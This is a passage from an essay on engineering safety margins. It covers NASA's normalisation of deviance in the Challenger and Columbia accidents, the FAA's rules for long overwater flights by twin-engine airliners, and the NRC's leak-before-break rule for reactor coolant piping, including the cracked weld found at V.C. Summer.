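Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing while it was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to show that the wing was unsafe before they could get the pictures that might have shown the damage. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the damage was serious, but the Board described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged edge and the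 orbiter broke up.

### Normalisation of deviance and the problem of hindsight

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the archives trying to explain Challenger's launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that she began by looking for broken rules, which she regarded as essential to misconduct. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, which included waivers.

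Vaughan described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, which can happen without anyone lying or being knowingly reckless with people's lives. Engineers notice a departure from the design, analyse it and decide it is acceptable. That decision becomes the starting point for judging the next departure, so each step looks small even when the total is large.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in NASA's decisions about foam. It also found that the programme's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them better. An independent reviewer could have asked how far the Shuttle had moved from its original requirements, rather than from the last accepted flight.

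Vaughan also warned that hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was. The signals that reached managers before Challenger were often mixed or weak, or so frequent that they seemed routine. In one chart, NASA counted erosion in only 6 of 171 field joints and stated that the primary ring had sealed in every joint examined. Besides the seal erosion and foam loss that led to the two fatal accidents, managers dealt with many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and the Shuttle would seldom have flown if they had stopped flights after every one.

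This is a good reason to be careful about blaming individuals, and it makes the Rogers Commission's view that the accident was predictable seem a little harsh. But the most important warnings were available before each shuttle was lost. In 1985 Thiokol could already see that a ring had eroded by more than twice its model's maximum. Its engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that July that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. In 2003 Boeing's engineers knew the size of the foam and the range of their model while Columbia was still in orbit.

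### When survival is evidence of a margin

A harmless result shows a safety margin only if engineers know how the harm occurs and at what point it begins. The lightning panel could learn from aircraft that flew near clouds because it had a danger level for the electric field and could tell how far below that level each reading was. A Shuttle that landed safely with a burned O-ring gave engineers no such measurement. The depth of the burn was a poor proxy because safety depended on whether the ring would seal before the joint opened, which was affected by temperature, the putty and how tightly the joint squeezed the ring.

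When the mechanism of a failure is unknown, safe flights count only as trials without a failure. By the 3/n bound, the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident ruled out a chance of seal failure above about 12% per flight, and only at the temperatures at which they had flown. The same limit applies to foam. The Board found that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off the tank, so it had no basis for predicting how large the next piece would be or where it would hit.

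In principle, Thiokol and NASA could have made a sound case for tolerating some O-ring erosion. Thiokol would have had to test joints that opened as they did in flight, with aged putty and tightly squeezed rings, at every temperature in which NASA might launch. NASA would also have had to set a condition for reinstating the stricter rule and bar managers from waiving it by themselves. For example, it could have required grounding the Shuttle after any damage to a secondary ring. The April 1985 flight would have met that condition nine months before Challenger's launch.

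After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the joint to limit how far it opened, and added a third O-ring and heaters. After Columbia, it removed the foam ramps from the bipod. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a different ramp on its tank but missed the orbiter. NASA removed that ramp as well before the next Shuttle launch, almost a year later.

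## Long flights over water with two engines

Aviation regulators had much more evidence when they relaxed a rule for twin-engine airliners than NASA had when it judged the Shuttle's booster seals from only 24 flights, because airlines already tracked how long their engines ran and how often they failed. From 1953, US rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could maintain on one engine. Many are now allowed to fly three hours or more from the nearest airport, provided that manufacturers and airlines show that the engines rarely fail and that the equipment needed for a long diversion works.

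### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

The hazard was the loss of both engines. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but the farther it is from an airport, the longer it depends on that engine. Regulators set the limit on this distance when airliners used piston engines, which have more rubbing and shaking parts than jet engines and broke down much more often. They assumed that twins were less safe than aircraft with three or four engines, particularly over very long distances, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003).

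Much more reliable twin-engine jets entered service in the 1980s, and airlines wanted to fly them directly across oceans. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that followed the 2003 proposal, describes how the agency relaxed the limit in steps. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 so that twins could fly between the United States and Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. It called these flights ETOPS, for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. In 2000 it added a 207-minute limit for the North Pacific, which airlines could use only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route. The 2007 rule let twins go further, with no fixed limit in some parts of the world.

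The FAA's main measure of safety is the number of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, averaged over 12 months. In 1985 the FAA set no limit on this rate and only required manufacturers to correct the causes of engine problems that had occurred in service. It first set numerical standards in the 1988 guidance, after airlines had begun ETOPS flights.

| Permitted diversion | Highest shutdown rate for the world fleet (per 1,000 engine-hours) | Rate above which an airline must review its own operations |
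|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The FAA treats the 207-minute exception as a 180-minute flight. If a fleet's rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer can still get approval for 120 minutes, but it must list the changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

A new combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA approves it. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that much service would produce about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced an alternative called "early ETOPS", which doesn't require a service record. Instead, the manufacturer must run demanding ground and flight tests and show that the new design is free of the flaws found in earlier ones.

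### What else the distance limit did

By keeping aircraft near an airport, the 60-minute rule also protected them in emergencies unrelated to their engines, since crews divert because of fires, sick passengers and loss of cabin pressure. The FAA therefore could not replace the rule with only a limit on engine shutdown rates. The ETOPS conditions have to replace these other protections too.

The FAA estimates that a cargo or baggage compartment catches fire about once in 10 million flight hours. Under ETOPS, the system that suppresses such fires must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes, in case the aircraft has to wait to land or make a second approach. The FAA's *Appendix K*, which sets the design standards, allows an aircraft a shorter maximum diversion than its engines would permit if one of its other systems cannot last that long. An aircraft whose fire suppression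 lasts 195 minutes is therefore limited to 180-minute diversions, even if its engines would permit longer ones.

The aircraft also needs at least three independent electrical generators. If it relies on an auxiliary power unit (a small extra engine that can supply electricity), that unit must be able to start after several hours in the cold at high altitude.

The FAA approves the airline separately from the aircraft. An airline normally needs a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before it may fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that limit before it may fly up to 180. It must plan each route around alternate airports with acceptable weather and rescue services, and monitor those airports during the flight. It must also load enough fuel to reach one of them in the worst case, such as a loss of cabin pressure, which forces the aircraft to descend into thicker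 air, where it burns fuel faster.

Before an ETOPS flight, the airline carries out the pre-departure service check set out in the FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. Mechanics verify the condition of every system that matters to a diversion, inspect the aircraft inside and out, and work out how quickly the engines are using oil. An authorised person must sign for the check before departure. Like the rover's check, this one covers the status of subsystems, but the FAA has also kept a distance limit on most routes.

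### The chance that both engines fail

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 2 in 100,000 chance of shutting down in any given hour. The chance that one of the two shuts down during a seven-hour flight is

2 × 7 × 0.00002 = 0.00028

or about 1 in 3,600. If the crew then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine also shuts down is

3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

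Multiplying these gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, or about 1 in 60 million. By the FAA's estimate, a cargo fire on the same flight is about 40 times as likely. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every diversion takes the full three hours, when many shutdowns would happen closer to an airport.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Length of diversion | Chance of losing both engines on a seven-hour flight |
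|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 in 14 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 1 in 60 million |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 1 in 240 million |
| 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 1 in 130 million |

The shutdown rate has a large effect because the calculation multiplies by it twice, once for each engine. A twin that only just met the standard for 120 minutes was about four times as likely to lose both engines as one that only just met the standard for 180. The 60-minute rule set no limit on the shutdown rate. A twin that stayed within an hour of an airport, but whose engines shut down 0.035 times per 1,000 hours, would be as likely to lose both as one flying three hours from an airport with a rate of 0.02.

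The FAA used a similar formula to justify going beyond 180 minutes:

exposure index = route length × average diversion distance × (shutdown rate)²

A 5,500-mile route with an average diversion of 800 nautical miles and a rate of 0.02 scores 1,760. If the rate halves, the average diversion can be four times as long with the same score. A working group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and regulators extended the comparison to larger aircraft and calculated that a three-engine airliner could have a rate of 0.2, twenty times the rate for a twin, without being more likely to suffer a critical loss of thrust.

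### One cause, several engines

All these figures assume that the engines fail independently. Suppose instead that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both on the seven-hour flight is then at least

0.00028 × 0.001 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

which is about 17 times the earlier estimate. Even if only one shutdown in 17,000 had such a cause, the total risk would double.

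Engineers can't measure a share that small the way they measure the shutdown rate. By the 3/n bound, they would need about 50,000 shutdowns without a common cause, which would take 2.5 billion engine-hours at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. Instead, they have to find possible common causes and remove them one by one, often after an accident or a near miss.

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, the crew shut down one engine because of low oil pressure and turned back to Miami. The other two engines stopped within the next 18 minutes. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine and landed safely, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*.

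Mechanics had left the O-ring seals off each engine's chip detector, a part of the oil system that catches metal fragments, and the oil had leaked out. If the engines failed independently at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour about once in 125 trillion hours. The 60-minute rule did not apply to aircraft with three engines, but the third engine did not protect against this mistake. The NTSB also blamed Eastern's managers for not acting effectively after similar incidents.

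The FAA now restricts work that could cause such a failure on a twin. An airline may not work on the same system for both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make the system fail. If it can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one who works on both. In either case, a qualified person must test the work on the ground, and the airline must also test it in flight if its maintenance programme requires that.

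Using different technicians would not have been enough at Eastern. Two mechanics serviced the engines, one working on two of them and the other on the third, and both left out the seals, according to the Aviation Lessons Unlearned blog post *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XXIX*. Servicing the engines on different days is safer, because a leak can then reveal the mistake while the other engines still have their seals.

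Both engines can also fail together because they share fuel. In August 2001, Air Transat flight 236, a twin-engine Airbus A330, ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided to a landing in the Azores. The crew did not realise that fuel was leaking on one side, and opened a valve that let fuel from the other side reach the leak. Even reliable engines stop without fuel, so a low shutdown rate does not protect an aircraft from this kind of failure.

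The FAA responded in its 2007 rule by requiring a low-fuel alert early enough for the crew to reach an alternate airport. The alert works as a simple leak monitor, a kind of status check that reactor operators also use. But the FAA exempted existing types of twin-engine aircraft on flights that stayed within 180 minutes of an airport, so the requirement did not apply to many of the aircraft already crossing the Atlantic.

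### The Trent 1000 restriction

The 2003 proposal also described how one engine failure could lead to another. When an engine stops, the crew increases the thrust of the remaining engine, which may fail under the extra load if it is already worn. In 2018 the FAA found that this could happen on Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, which powered about a quarter of all 787s. The agency cut these planes' permitted diversion time from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

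The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) attributes the cut to the risk that the remaining engine would also fail during a long diversion. Several of the engines had failed over the previous year because blades or seals broke, and inspectors had found many more cracked blades. Rolls-Royce then discovered that, at high thrust and under certain temperatures and altitudes, one row of compressor blades vibrated strongly at their natural frequency, which gradually weakened them until they could break. The remaining engine might run at high thrust for hours during a long diversion, so it was most likely to fail when the aircraft depended on it completely.

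A fleet's shutdown rate probably wouldn't reveal this problem. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, a fleet has only about 20 shutdowns in a million engine hours, so engineers see very few long diversions on one engine. The double-failure estimate uses the same rate for both engines, although after the first shuts down, the second has to work much harder than it did on most of the flights used to calculate that rate.

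Cutting the limit from 330 minutes to 140 reduces the longest period on one engine by 58%. It should reduce the risk by more than that, because the damage builds up over time. The FAA also limited the aircraft's weight so that the remaining engine would need less thrust. Nine days later, it replaced the directive with one that updated these limits. For one version of the 787-9, the maximum weight at the start of the remote part of a route was 528,900 pounds (240 tonnes) in standard temperatures and 451,100 pounds (205 tonnes) in air 25 °C warmer. The directive banned ETOPS flights in air hotter than that, and at any temperature for engines with three of the thrust ratings.

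European regulators used a different proxy, the number of flights on a set of blades. According to an FAA notice (2018), they let engines with new or refurbished blades continue unrestricted ETOPS flights for up to 300 flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). This count is closer to the hazard than the distance from an airport, although it doesn't measure how long the blades have spent at the damaging thrust.

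The restriction had much the same effect as a reinstatement condition, but the FAA did not cite any of its preset shutdown rates in the directive. It acted on the engine failures and Rolls-Royce's explanation of the cracks, using its general power to correct unsafe conditions. It gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals and did not wait for public comments. Unlike Mulloy, who waived the Shuttle's launch constraint himself, an airline cannot waive such a directive on its own.

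In January 2019 the FAA (2019) reported the same vibration problem in an earlier version of the engine, Package B, and limited ETOPS flights for 787-8s that used it. By then Rolls-Royce had redesigned the blade for the later version, Package C. Its *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement* says that aircraft with the new blade no longer need repeated inspections and can again fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. Installing the new blade took time because Package C engines powered 170 aircraft.

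Rolls-Royce has since worked on other parts that wore out too quickly, mainly to let the engines run longer between overhauls. AIN's *Rolls-Royce Launches Trent 1000 Durability Enhancements* (2025) describes a first set of changes, including 40% more cooling for the new high-pressure turbine blades, and a second set planned for early 2026. The trade site Avi-Go reports in *Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 XE Blade Redesign Triples Overhaul Interval* that about half of the world's Trent-powered 787s have received the upgrade and that Rolls-Royce aims to finish the rest in 2027.

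### The objections and the record

In its 2003 proposal, the FAA sought to extend some of the ETOPS rules to aircraft with three or four engines and to charter operators. Most of the objections came from charter operators and from companies that built or flew the three- and four-engine aircraft. They argued that 35 years of safe flying had shown such rules to be unnecessary, much as the Nimrod's safety case had relied on that aircraft's long service.

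The FAA answered by citing a Boeing study of cabin pressure loss. On a 16-hour route, a four-engine airliner with normal fuel reserves could spend more than five hours unable to reach either end if it had to fly at 10,000 feet. The agency therefore required passenger aircraft with three or four engines to follow ETOPS rules when more than 180 minutes from an airport. But it dropped the special maintenance programme for them and exempted cargo aircraft from most of the rule because of the cost.

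Airlines with two-engine aircraft worried that the shutdown limits would treat small fleets unfairly. Ten aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns a year and stay below it. The FAA agreed not to withdraw an airline's approval only because of a high rate. It investigates first, and may then shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval if it finds a common cause that the airline has not corrected. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves more to the regulator's judgement than automatic withdrawal would.

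The record since 1985 supports the FAA's view that engines had become reliable enough. ETOPS flights increased from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once thought possible. The agency credits better designs and the maintenance that ETOPS requires, so the relaxation probably made the engines safer.

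The record is much less informative about double failures. At the estimated rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, 1,000 flights a day would produce one independent double failure in about 160 years, so a few decades without one could not show whether the estimate is correct. Air Transat's fuel leak matters more, because even if it were the only total loss of power in 10 million flights, the rate of such losses would be about six times the estimate for independent failures.

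European regulators objected that the FAA's shutdown rate limit of 0.01 for flights beyond 180 minutes did not depend on the length of the diversion. They preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for ten hours. The FAA replied that at 0.01, only systems such as fire suppression, not the engines, would restrict how far a twin could fly. In 2018, however, problems with the Trent 1000's compressor blades restricted how far twins with that engine could fly. The European scale would probably not have prevented this, because it was also based on shutdown rates, which airlines had recorded mostly on flights with both engines running.

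## Pipe breaks and leak detection in reactors

US reactor operators once had to protect their plants against a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They fitted heavy steel restraints to hold the broken ends and shields to stop the jets of water. In 1986 and 1987 the NRC let them remove or leave out this hardware if they could show that a cracked pipe would leak noticeably long before it could break. This reasoning depended on corrosion not cracking the pipes. In 2000, workers at a plant in South Carolina found a corrosion crack in one of these pipes.

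### From an upper bound to steel restraints

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive hot water at high pressure around a loop between the core and the steam generators. To decide how strong the containment building around this loop should be, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated US reactors before the NRC, assumed the worst possible leak. This was a "double-ended guillotine break", in which the largest pipe breaks completely in two and water pours from both ends. The commission later used the same break to size the emergency cooling system, which keeps the core covered with water after a leak.

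According to the NRC task group report *Evaluation of Potential for Pipe Breaks* (1984), the pipe break began as a hypothetical case, but regulators gradually came to treat it as an accident that might really happen. They therefore had to consider its other effects. The broken ends of the pipe could whip around and smash other equipment. Pressure could also drop on one side of the reactor vessel before the other, pushing the vessel sideways. General Design Criterion 4, one of the NRC's basic rules for reactors, required operators to protect safety equipment against these "dynamic effects".

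Pipe restraints are meant to limit the damage if a pipe breaks. The nuclear industry estimated that a typical plant had 250 to 400 of them, which cost $20 million to $40 million in total to design, buy and install. A restraint fits closely around its pipe and often covers a weld that inspectors need to examine, which could make cracks harder to find. Workers had to remove the restraint for inspections and then put it back, and they received radiation while they did so. If a restraint accidentally touched the pipe, it could stop the metal from expanding as it heated, and the extra stress might make a crack slightly more likely.

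The NRC compared these drawbacks with the benefits for 16 older Westinghouse reactors that would have needed new restraints and stronger supports. It measured radiation exposure in man-rem, a unit for the sum of everyone's doses.

| Effect of the added hardware at 16 reactors | Best estimate | Estimate most favourable to the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Dose avoided in accidents | 4 man-rem | 67 man-rem |
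| Dose to workers from installation and upkeep | 11,000 man-rem | 3,500 man-rem |

Even on the estimates most favourable to the hardware, it would have caused about 50 times as much radiation exposure as it prevented. Using the common rule of thumb of one fatal cancer per 2,000 man-rem, the best estimate implies five or six deaths among workers. The work would also have cost about $110 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity.

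This comparison doesn't need a very accurate estimate of how often pipes break, because breaks would have to be about 2,600 times as likely as the NRC thought for the two doses to be equal. The case for doing without restraints is weaker at a plant that already has them, because its workers have already received the dose from installing them. Removing them would mainly make inspection and maintenance easier.

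### Why a tough pipe should leak first

Leak-before-break is the claim that a crack in a tough pipe will grow through the wall and leak while the rest of the pipe is still strong enough to hold. *Application of Leak-Before-Break to Small Diameter Stainless Steel Piping in PWRs* (2021) states that the crack must grow mainly through the wall, rather than around or along the pipe. Operators then have time to notice the leak and shut down the reactor.

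For stainless steel, engineers can estimate the remaining strength with a fairly simple calculation. They assume that the pipe fails when all the uncracked metal in its cross-section is stretching at once. The NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007) gives the bending stress at which this happens as

S = (2σ ÷ π) × (2 sin β − sin θ)

where β = ½ × (π − θ − πP ÷ σ)

Here θ is half the angle that the crack covers around the pipe, σ is the stress at which the metal stretches freely, and P is the steady pull along the pipe, mostly from water pressure. The table applies the formula to an invented pipe with an inside diameter of 29 inches (74 cm) and a wall 2.5 inches (6.4 cm) thick. In this example, σ is 51,000 pounds per square inch and P is 6,000.

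| Length of crack through the wall | Share of circumference | Bending stress the pipe can carry (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64,000 |
| 10 inches | 10% | 51,000 |
| 20 inches | 20% | 38,000 |
| 30 inches | 30% | 25,000 |
| 40 inches | 40% | 13,000 |
| 50 inches | 50% | 4,000 |

A crack 10 inches long lets out a lot of water but takes away only a fifth of the pipe's bending strength.

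Researchers had tested this kind of calculation by bending cracked stainless-steel pipes 2, 4 and 16 inches in diameter until they failed, and the NRC's task group found excellent agreement between the calculations and the test results. In West Germany, engineers put long flaws into pressure vessels that simulated reactor pipes. At operating pressure, a vessel with a flaw around its circumference burst only if the flaw was improbably long and deep.

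Most of the pipes in these tests were only 2 to 8 inches across, and few tests combined bending with internal pressure, as happens in a reactor. The task group also compared more elaborate methods, which calculate the energy that drives a crack to grow. These methods misestimated the load at which a crack began to grow by up to 30%, and the driving energy by up to a factor of ten. Some of these errors overstated the pipe's strength. The group asked for tests on larger pipes and recommended generous safety factors in the meantime.

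In a later research programme, the NRC studied the questions that still seemed most serious. It reported that many affected leak-before-break less than it had expected.

### The analysis and its safety factors

An operator who wants to drop the restraints has to analyse a whole run of piping, not just a convenient weld. The steps in the NRC's procedure are:

1. Rule out the causes of failure that would make the argument invalid, such as corrosion, fatigue and water hammer (a sudden surge of pressure in the pipe).
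2. Find the place where high stress and weak material combine most unfavourably, using the pipe as built rather than as drawn.
3. Imagine a crack right through the wall at that place, long enough to leak ten times as fast as the smallest leak the plant's instruments can detect.
4. Calculate the critical length, at which the crack would break the pipe under normal loads plus the strongest earthquake the plant is designed for. It must be at least twice the length of the leaking crack.
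5. Show that the leaking crack would stay stable even if those loads were 1.4 times as large.

Suppose the instruments in the invented example can detect a leak of 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, and a 12-inch crack would leak 10 gallons a minute. If normal loads and the earthquake together put a bending stress of 25,000 pounds per square inch on the pipe, the critical length is about 30 inches. That is 2.5 times the length of the leaking crack, so the pipe passes step 4. When the engineers multiply the bending stress by 1.4, the critical length falls to about 22 inches, still longer than the 12-inch crack, so the pipe also passes step 5.

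The factor of ten on leakage allows for dirt plugging a crack, people misreading instruments, and uncertainty in the leak calculation. Operators may use a smaller factor if they justify it in detail. They detect leaks mainly by measuring the water that collects in a sump and the radioactivity in the air. The NRC recommended instruments that could detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute within an hour, but four of the eight plants it reviewed could not do this. Operators of most pressurised-water reactors checked for leaks only every 12 hours. These delays are a serious problem only if the pipe has some fault other than a crack that takes years to grow.

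### Pipes that fail the screening

On 5 November 1983, a pipe at a West German test reactor snapped in two with no detectable leak beforehand. The facility no longer held any nuclear material, and its staff were raising the pressure for an experiment. The broken end swung back and forth, and a piece with a heavy valve attached flew off and landed about 5 metres away. The staff calculated that a leak of even 2 litres an hour would have noticeably raised the humidity in the room, but their instruments had recorded no change.

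The pipe wall should have been 20 mm thick where it failed, but it measured only 5.5 mm after the break. Water high in oxygen had corroded the overstressed metal, and investigators counted about 60 flaws. Leak-before-break analysis would not have been valid for this pipe, but an engineer working from the drawings and assuming clean water would not have known that.

Corrosion can also cause leak detection to fail in a pipe of the correct thickness. Stress corrosion cracking, which occurs when a susceptible metal is under tension in the wrong kind of water, can start at many points around a pipe. The cracks then join into a long ring before any part of it gets through the wall. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, a short connecting piece leaked 3 gallons a minute, which was below the limit at almost all reactors of its type. An operator decided to shut down anyway. The crack ran almost all the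 way around the piece. It had gone through the wall for about a fifth of the circumference, and half to three-quarters of the way through elsewhere. Seven similar parts were also badly cracked but had not leaked.

Duane Arnold was a boiling-water reactor, a type already well known for stress corrosion. The NRC's first amendment to General Design Criterion 4, in April 1986, therefore covered only the main coolant pipes of pressurised-water reactors. The second, in October 1987, extended the method to other high-pressure piping that passed the screening, as an internal NRC review explains. In comments attached to an advisory committee's letter to the NRC, some experts argued that boiling-water reactors should stay excluded for the time being, even if operators treated the welds and improved the water. The NRC was a little more lenient and was willing to consider a susceptible pipe if the operator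 used two separate treatments against corrosion and the pipe contained no large flaws.

### What the NRC kept

The NRC dropped only the requirement to protect against dynamic effects. Operators still had to design the emergency cooling system and the containment for a complete break of the largest pipe, and test safety equipment for the heat and steam that would follow. If the leak-before-break argument proved wrong, the plant would still have enough cooling water and a building strong enough to hold the steam.

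The 1984 task group admitted that its reasons were partly practical. It recognized that if a pipe never breaks, the large cooling system is unnecessary too, but it set that question aside so that the NRC could adopt the narrower change sooner. West Germany made a similar compromise. It assumed a hole of only a tenth of the pipe's cross-section when designing for jets and reaction forces, but still assumed a full break for emergency cooling and containment.

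The remaining protections partly depend on the ones the NRC let operators remove. Some of the restraints and shields protected the safety systems. Without them, a whipping pipe could damage the emergency cooling equipment that the plant needs after a break. The defence in depth is therefore stronger against the loss of water than against the mechanical damage a broken pipe can cause.

Leak detection also cannot prevent a sound pipe from breaking because its supports collapse or something falls on it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated how often each kind of failure would occur at Westinghouse plants in the eastern and midwestern United States.

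| Event | Middle estimate per plant-year |
|---|---|
| A crack leaks 3 gallons a minute | 1 in 9 million |
| A growing crack breaks the pipe | 1 in 230 billion |
| An earthquake breaks the supports and then the pipe | 1 in 10 million |

The first two figures imply about 25,000 leaks for every break from a growing crack, which supports leak-before-break. But an earthquake was about as likely to break the pipe without warning as a crack was to make it leak. The laboratory overstated the danger by assuming that the failure of any critical support would break the pipe. Even so, the safety of the change depended more on strong supports than on leak detectors. The task group therefore recommended that existing plants keep the full safety margins on their supports.

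The figure of 1 in 230 billion deserves less trust than the others. The laboratory calculated how manufacturing flaws would grow under repeated loads. It was still developing a model of stress corrosion, and that model was for boiling-water reactors. Its estimate for pressurised-water reactors therefore showed that breaks were extremely rare if nothing except repeated loads damaged the metal.

### The cracked weld at V.C. Summer

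On 7 October 2000, the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina shut down to refuel. Workers inspecting the containment building found a large deposit of boron on a "hot leg", a pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor vessel. Operators dissolve boron in the cooling water to help control the reactor, and it stays behind when leaking water evaporates. Five days later, workers applied a dye that seeps into cracks. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for October 13, 2000* (2000), the dye revealed a hairline crack about 4 inches long around the pipe, in the weld joining the pipe to the vessel.

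The operator cut out the weld and examined it in a laboratory. The NRC's *Information Notice 2000-17, Supplement 2* describes a crack about 2.5 inches long that ran along the pipe instead of around it. A crack has to run around a pipe to cut it in two. The width of the weld also limits how long a crack along the pipe can grow, because the steels on either side resist this kind of corrosion much better than the nickel alloy between them.

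The cause was primary water stress corrosion cracking, which the screening was supposed to exclude. According to slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the first radiograph, taken with only a fifth of the weld metal in place, showed trapped slag, pores and places where the metal had not fused. The NRC's special inspection team reported that extensive repairs in 1978 had left the weld under high tension, which contributed to the corrosion. The weld had nevertheless met every requirement of the engineering code throughout its life.

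The inspectors called the leak small and concluded that it had lasted several months. It was evidently less than 1 gallon a minute, because the plant kept running until its planned shutdown. Operators of pressurised-water reactors had to act if more than that was leaking from an unknown source. The operator had unknowingly broken the plant's licence, under which any leak through the wall of the cooling system, however small, requires the operator to begin shutting down within hours.

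Some engineers in the industry said the incident proved leak-before-break, because the pipe leaked and did not break. They were partly right. The analysis was meant to show only that instruments would detect a crack long before it became dangerous, not that they would detect every crack, and a 2.5-inch crack was far from breaking this pipe. But people found the crack by looking at the pipe, after the leak detectors that were supposed to replace the restraints had failed to detect it.

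The incident was also a poor test of leak-before-break for the most dangerous kind of crack. Reviewers for the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, say that long cracks around the inside of a pipe are the greatest threat to leak-before-break, and that stress corrosion is their most common cause in nuclear plants. At V.C. Summer, the corrosion happened to produce a short crack in the less dangerous direction. At another US plant, Wolf Creek in Kansas, a 2006 inspection found signs of cracks running around the welds of smaller pipes connected to the pressuriser, the tank that controls the cooling system's pressure.

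### Repairing the argument after the rule had changed

An expert told the NRC's advisory committee in March 2001 that these pipes had been approved largely because of their good service record. But this kind of corrosion can take decades to appear, so the early years of service gave little evidence about whether it would occur. The Nimrod's owners made a similar mistake when they relied on the aircraft's 30 years of flying.

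V.C. Summer's operator replaced the weld with Alloy 52/152, a nickel alloy that resists the corrosion better than the old Alloy 82/182. The NRC's staff did their own calculation for the flaws that inspectors suspected in other welds at the plant, assuming a deliberately fast rate of crack growth. Inspectors also found stress corrosion cracks in the same type of weld at two Swedish reactors, Ringhals 3 and 4. Ringhals 3 kept running with its cracks, which had grown 4 to 7 mm deeper by June 2001.

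EPRI acknowledged that the industry had begun to question whether leak-before-break was valid at Alloy 82/182 welds. In its 2007 procedure, the NRC identified the corrosion as an active problem in those alloys and advised designers of new reactors not to use them. It has since required existing plants to inspect these welds regularly. Operators can also cover a weld with a layer of corrosion-resistant metal, or squeeze the pipe so its inner surface is no longer under tension.

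These measures reduced the danger but did not restore the original argument, which excluded pipes that might corrode. General Design Criterion 4 requires an "extremely low" probability of rupture. The NRC had accepted the safety factors in place of a calculated probability, but only for pipes that passed the screening. Pipes that no longer passed needed a calculated probability.

The NRC and EPRI jointly developed a computer code for this called xLPR (Extremely Low Probability of Rupture). It simulates the life of a weld many times, varying the stresses and material properties. In each simulation, cracks may start through corrosion and grow, and the code records whether the weld leaks or breaks. Analysts can then see how many breaks the plant would have prevented by inspecting the weld or detecting a leak. In studies of Westinghouse coolant pipes published from 2021 onwards, NRC staff found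 that the chance of a break remained extremely low when they accounted for inspections and leak detection.

This is better evidence than the Livermore estimate because the calculation includes the corrosion that the older model left out. The calculation still depends on how well researchers know when cracks start and what stresses old repairs left behind. V.C. Summer's 1978 repairs show how much one weld can differ from the rest. Regular inspections help because they can reveal cracks that grow faster than the model predicts.

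On this evidence the relaxation remains justified, although the NRC approved it on a premise that turned out to be false. None of the main coolant pipes has broken. If one had, the emergency cooling system and containment would have limited the consequences, and the comparison of radiation doses still favours leaving out the restraints unless breaks are thousands of times as likely as the NRC estimated. The NRC's staff have since proposed designing emergency cooling around a smaller "transition break size", based partly on experts' estimates of how often pipes of each size break. That change would need a stronger case than the earlier relaxation did, because it would weaken the protection that made an error about corrosion tolerable.

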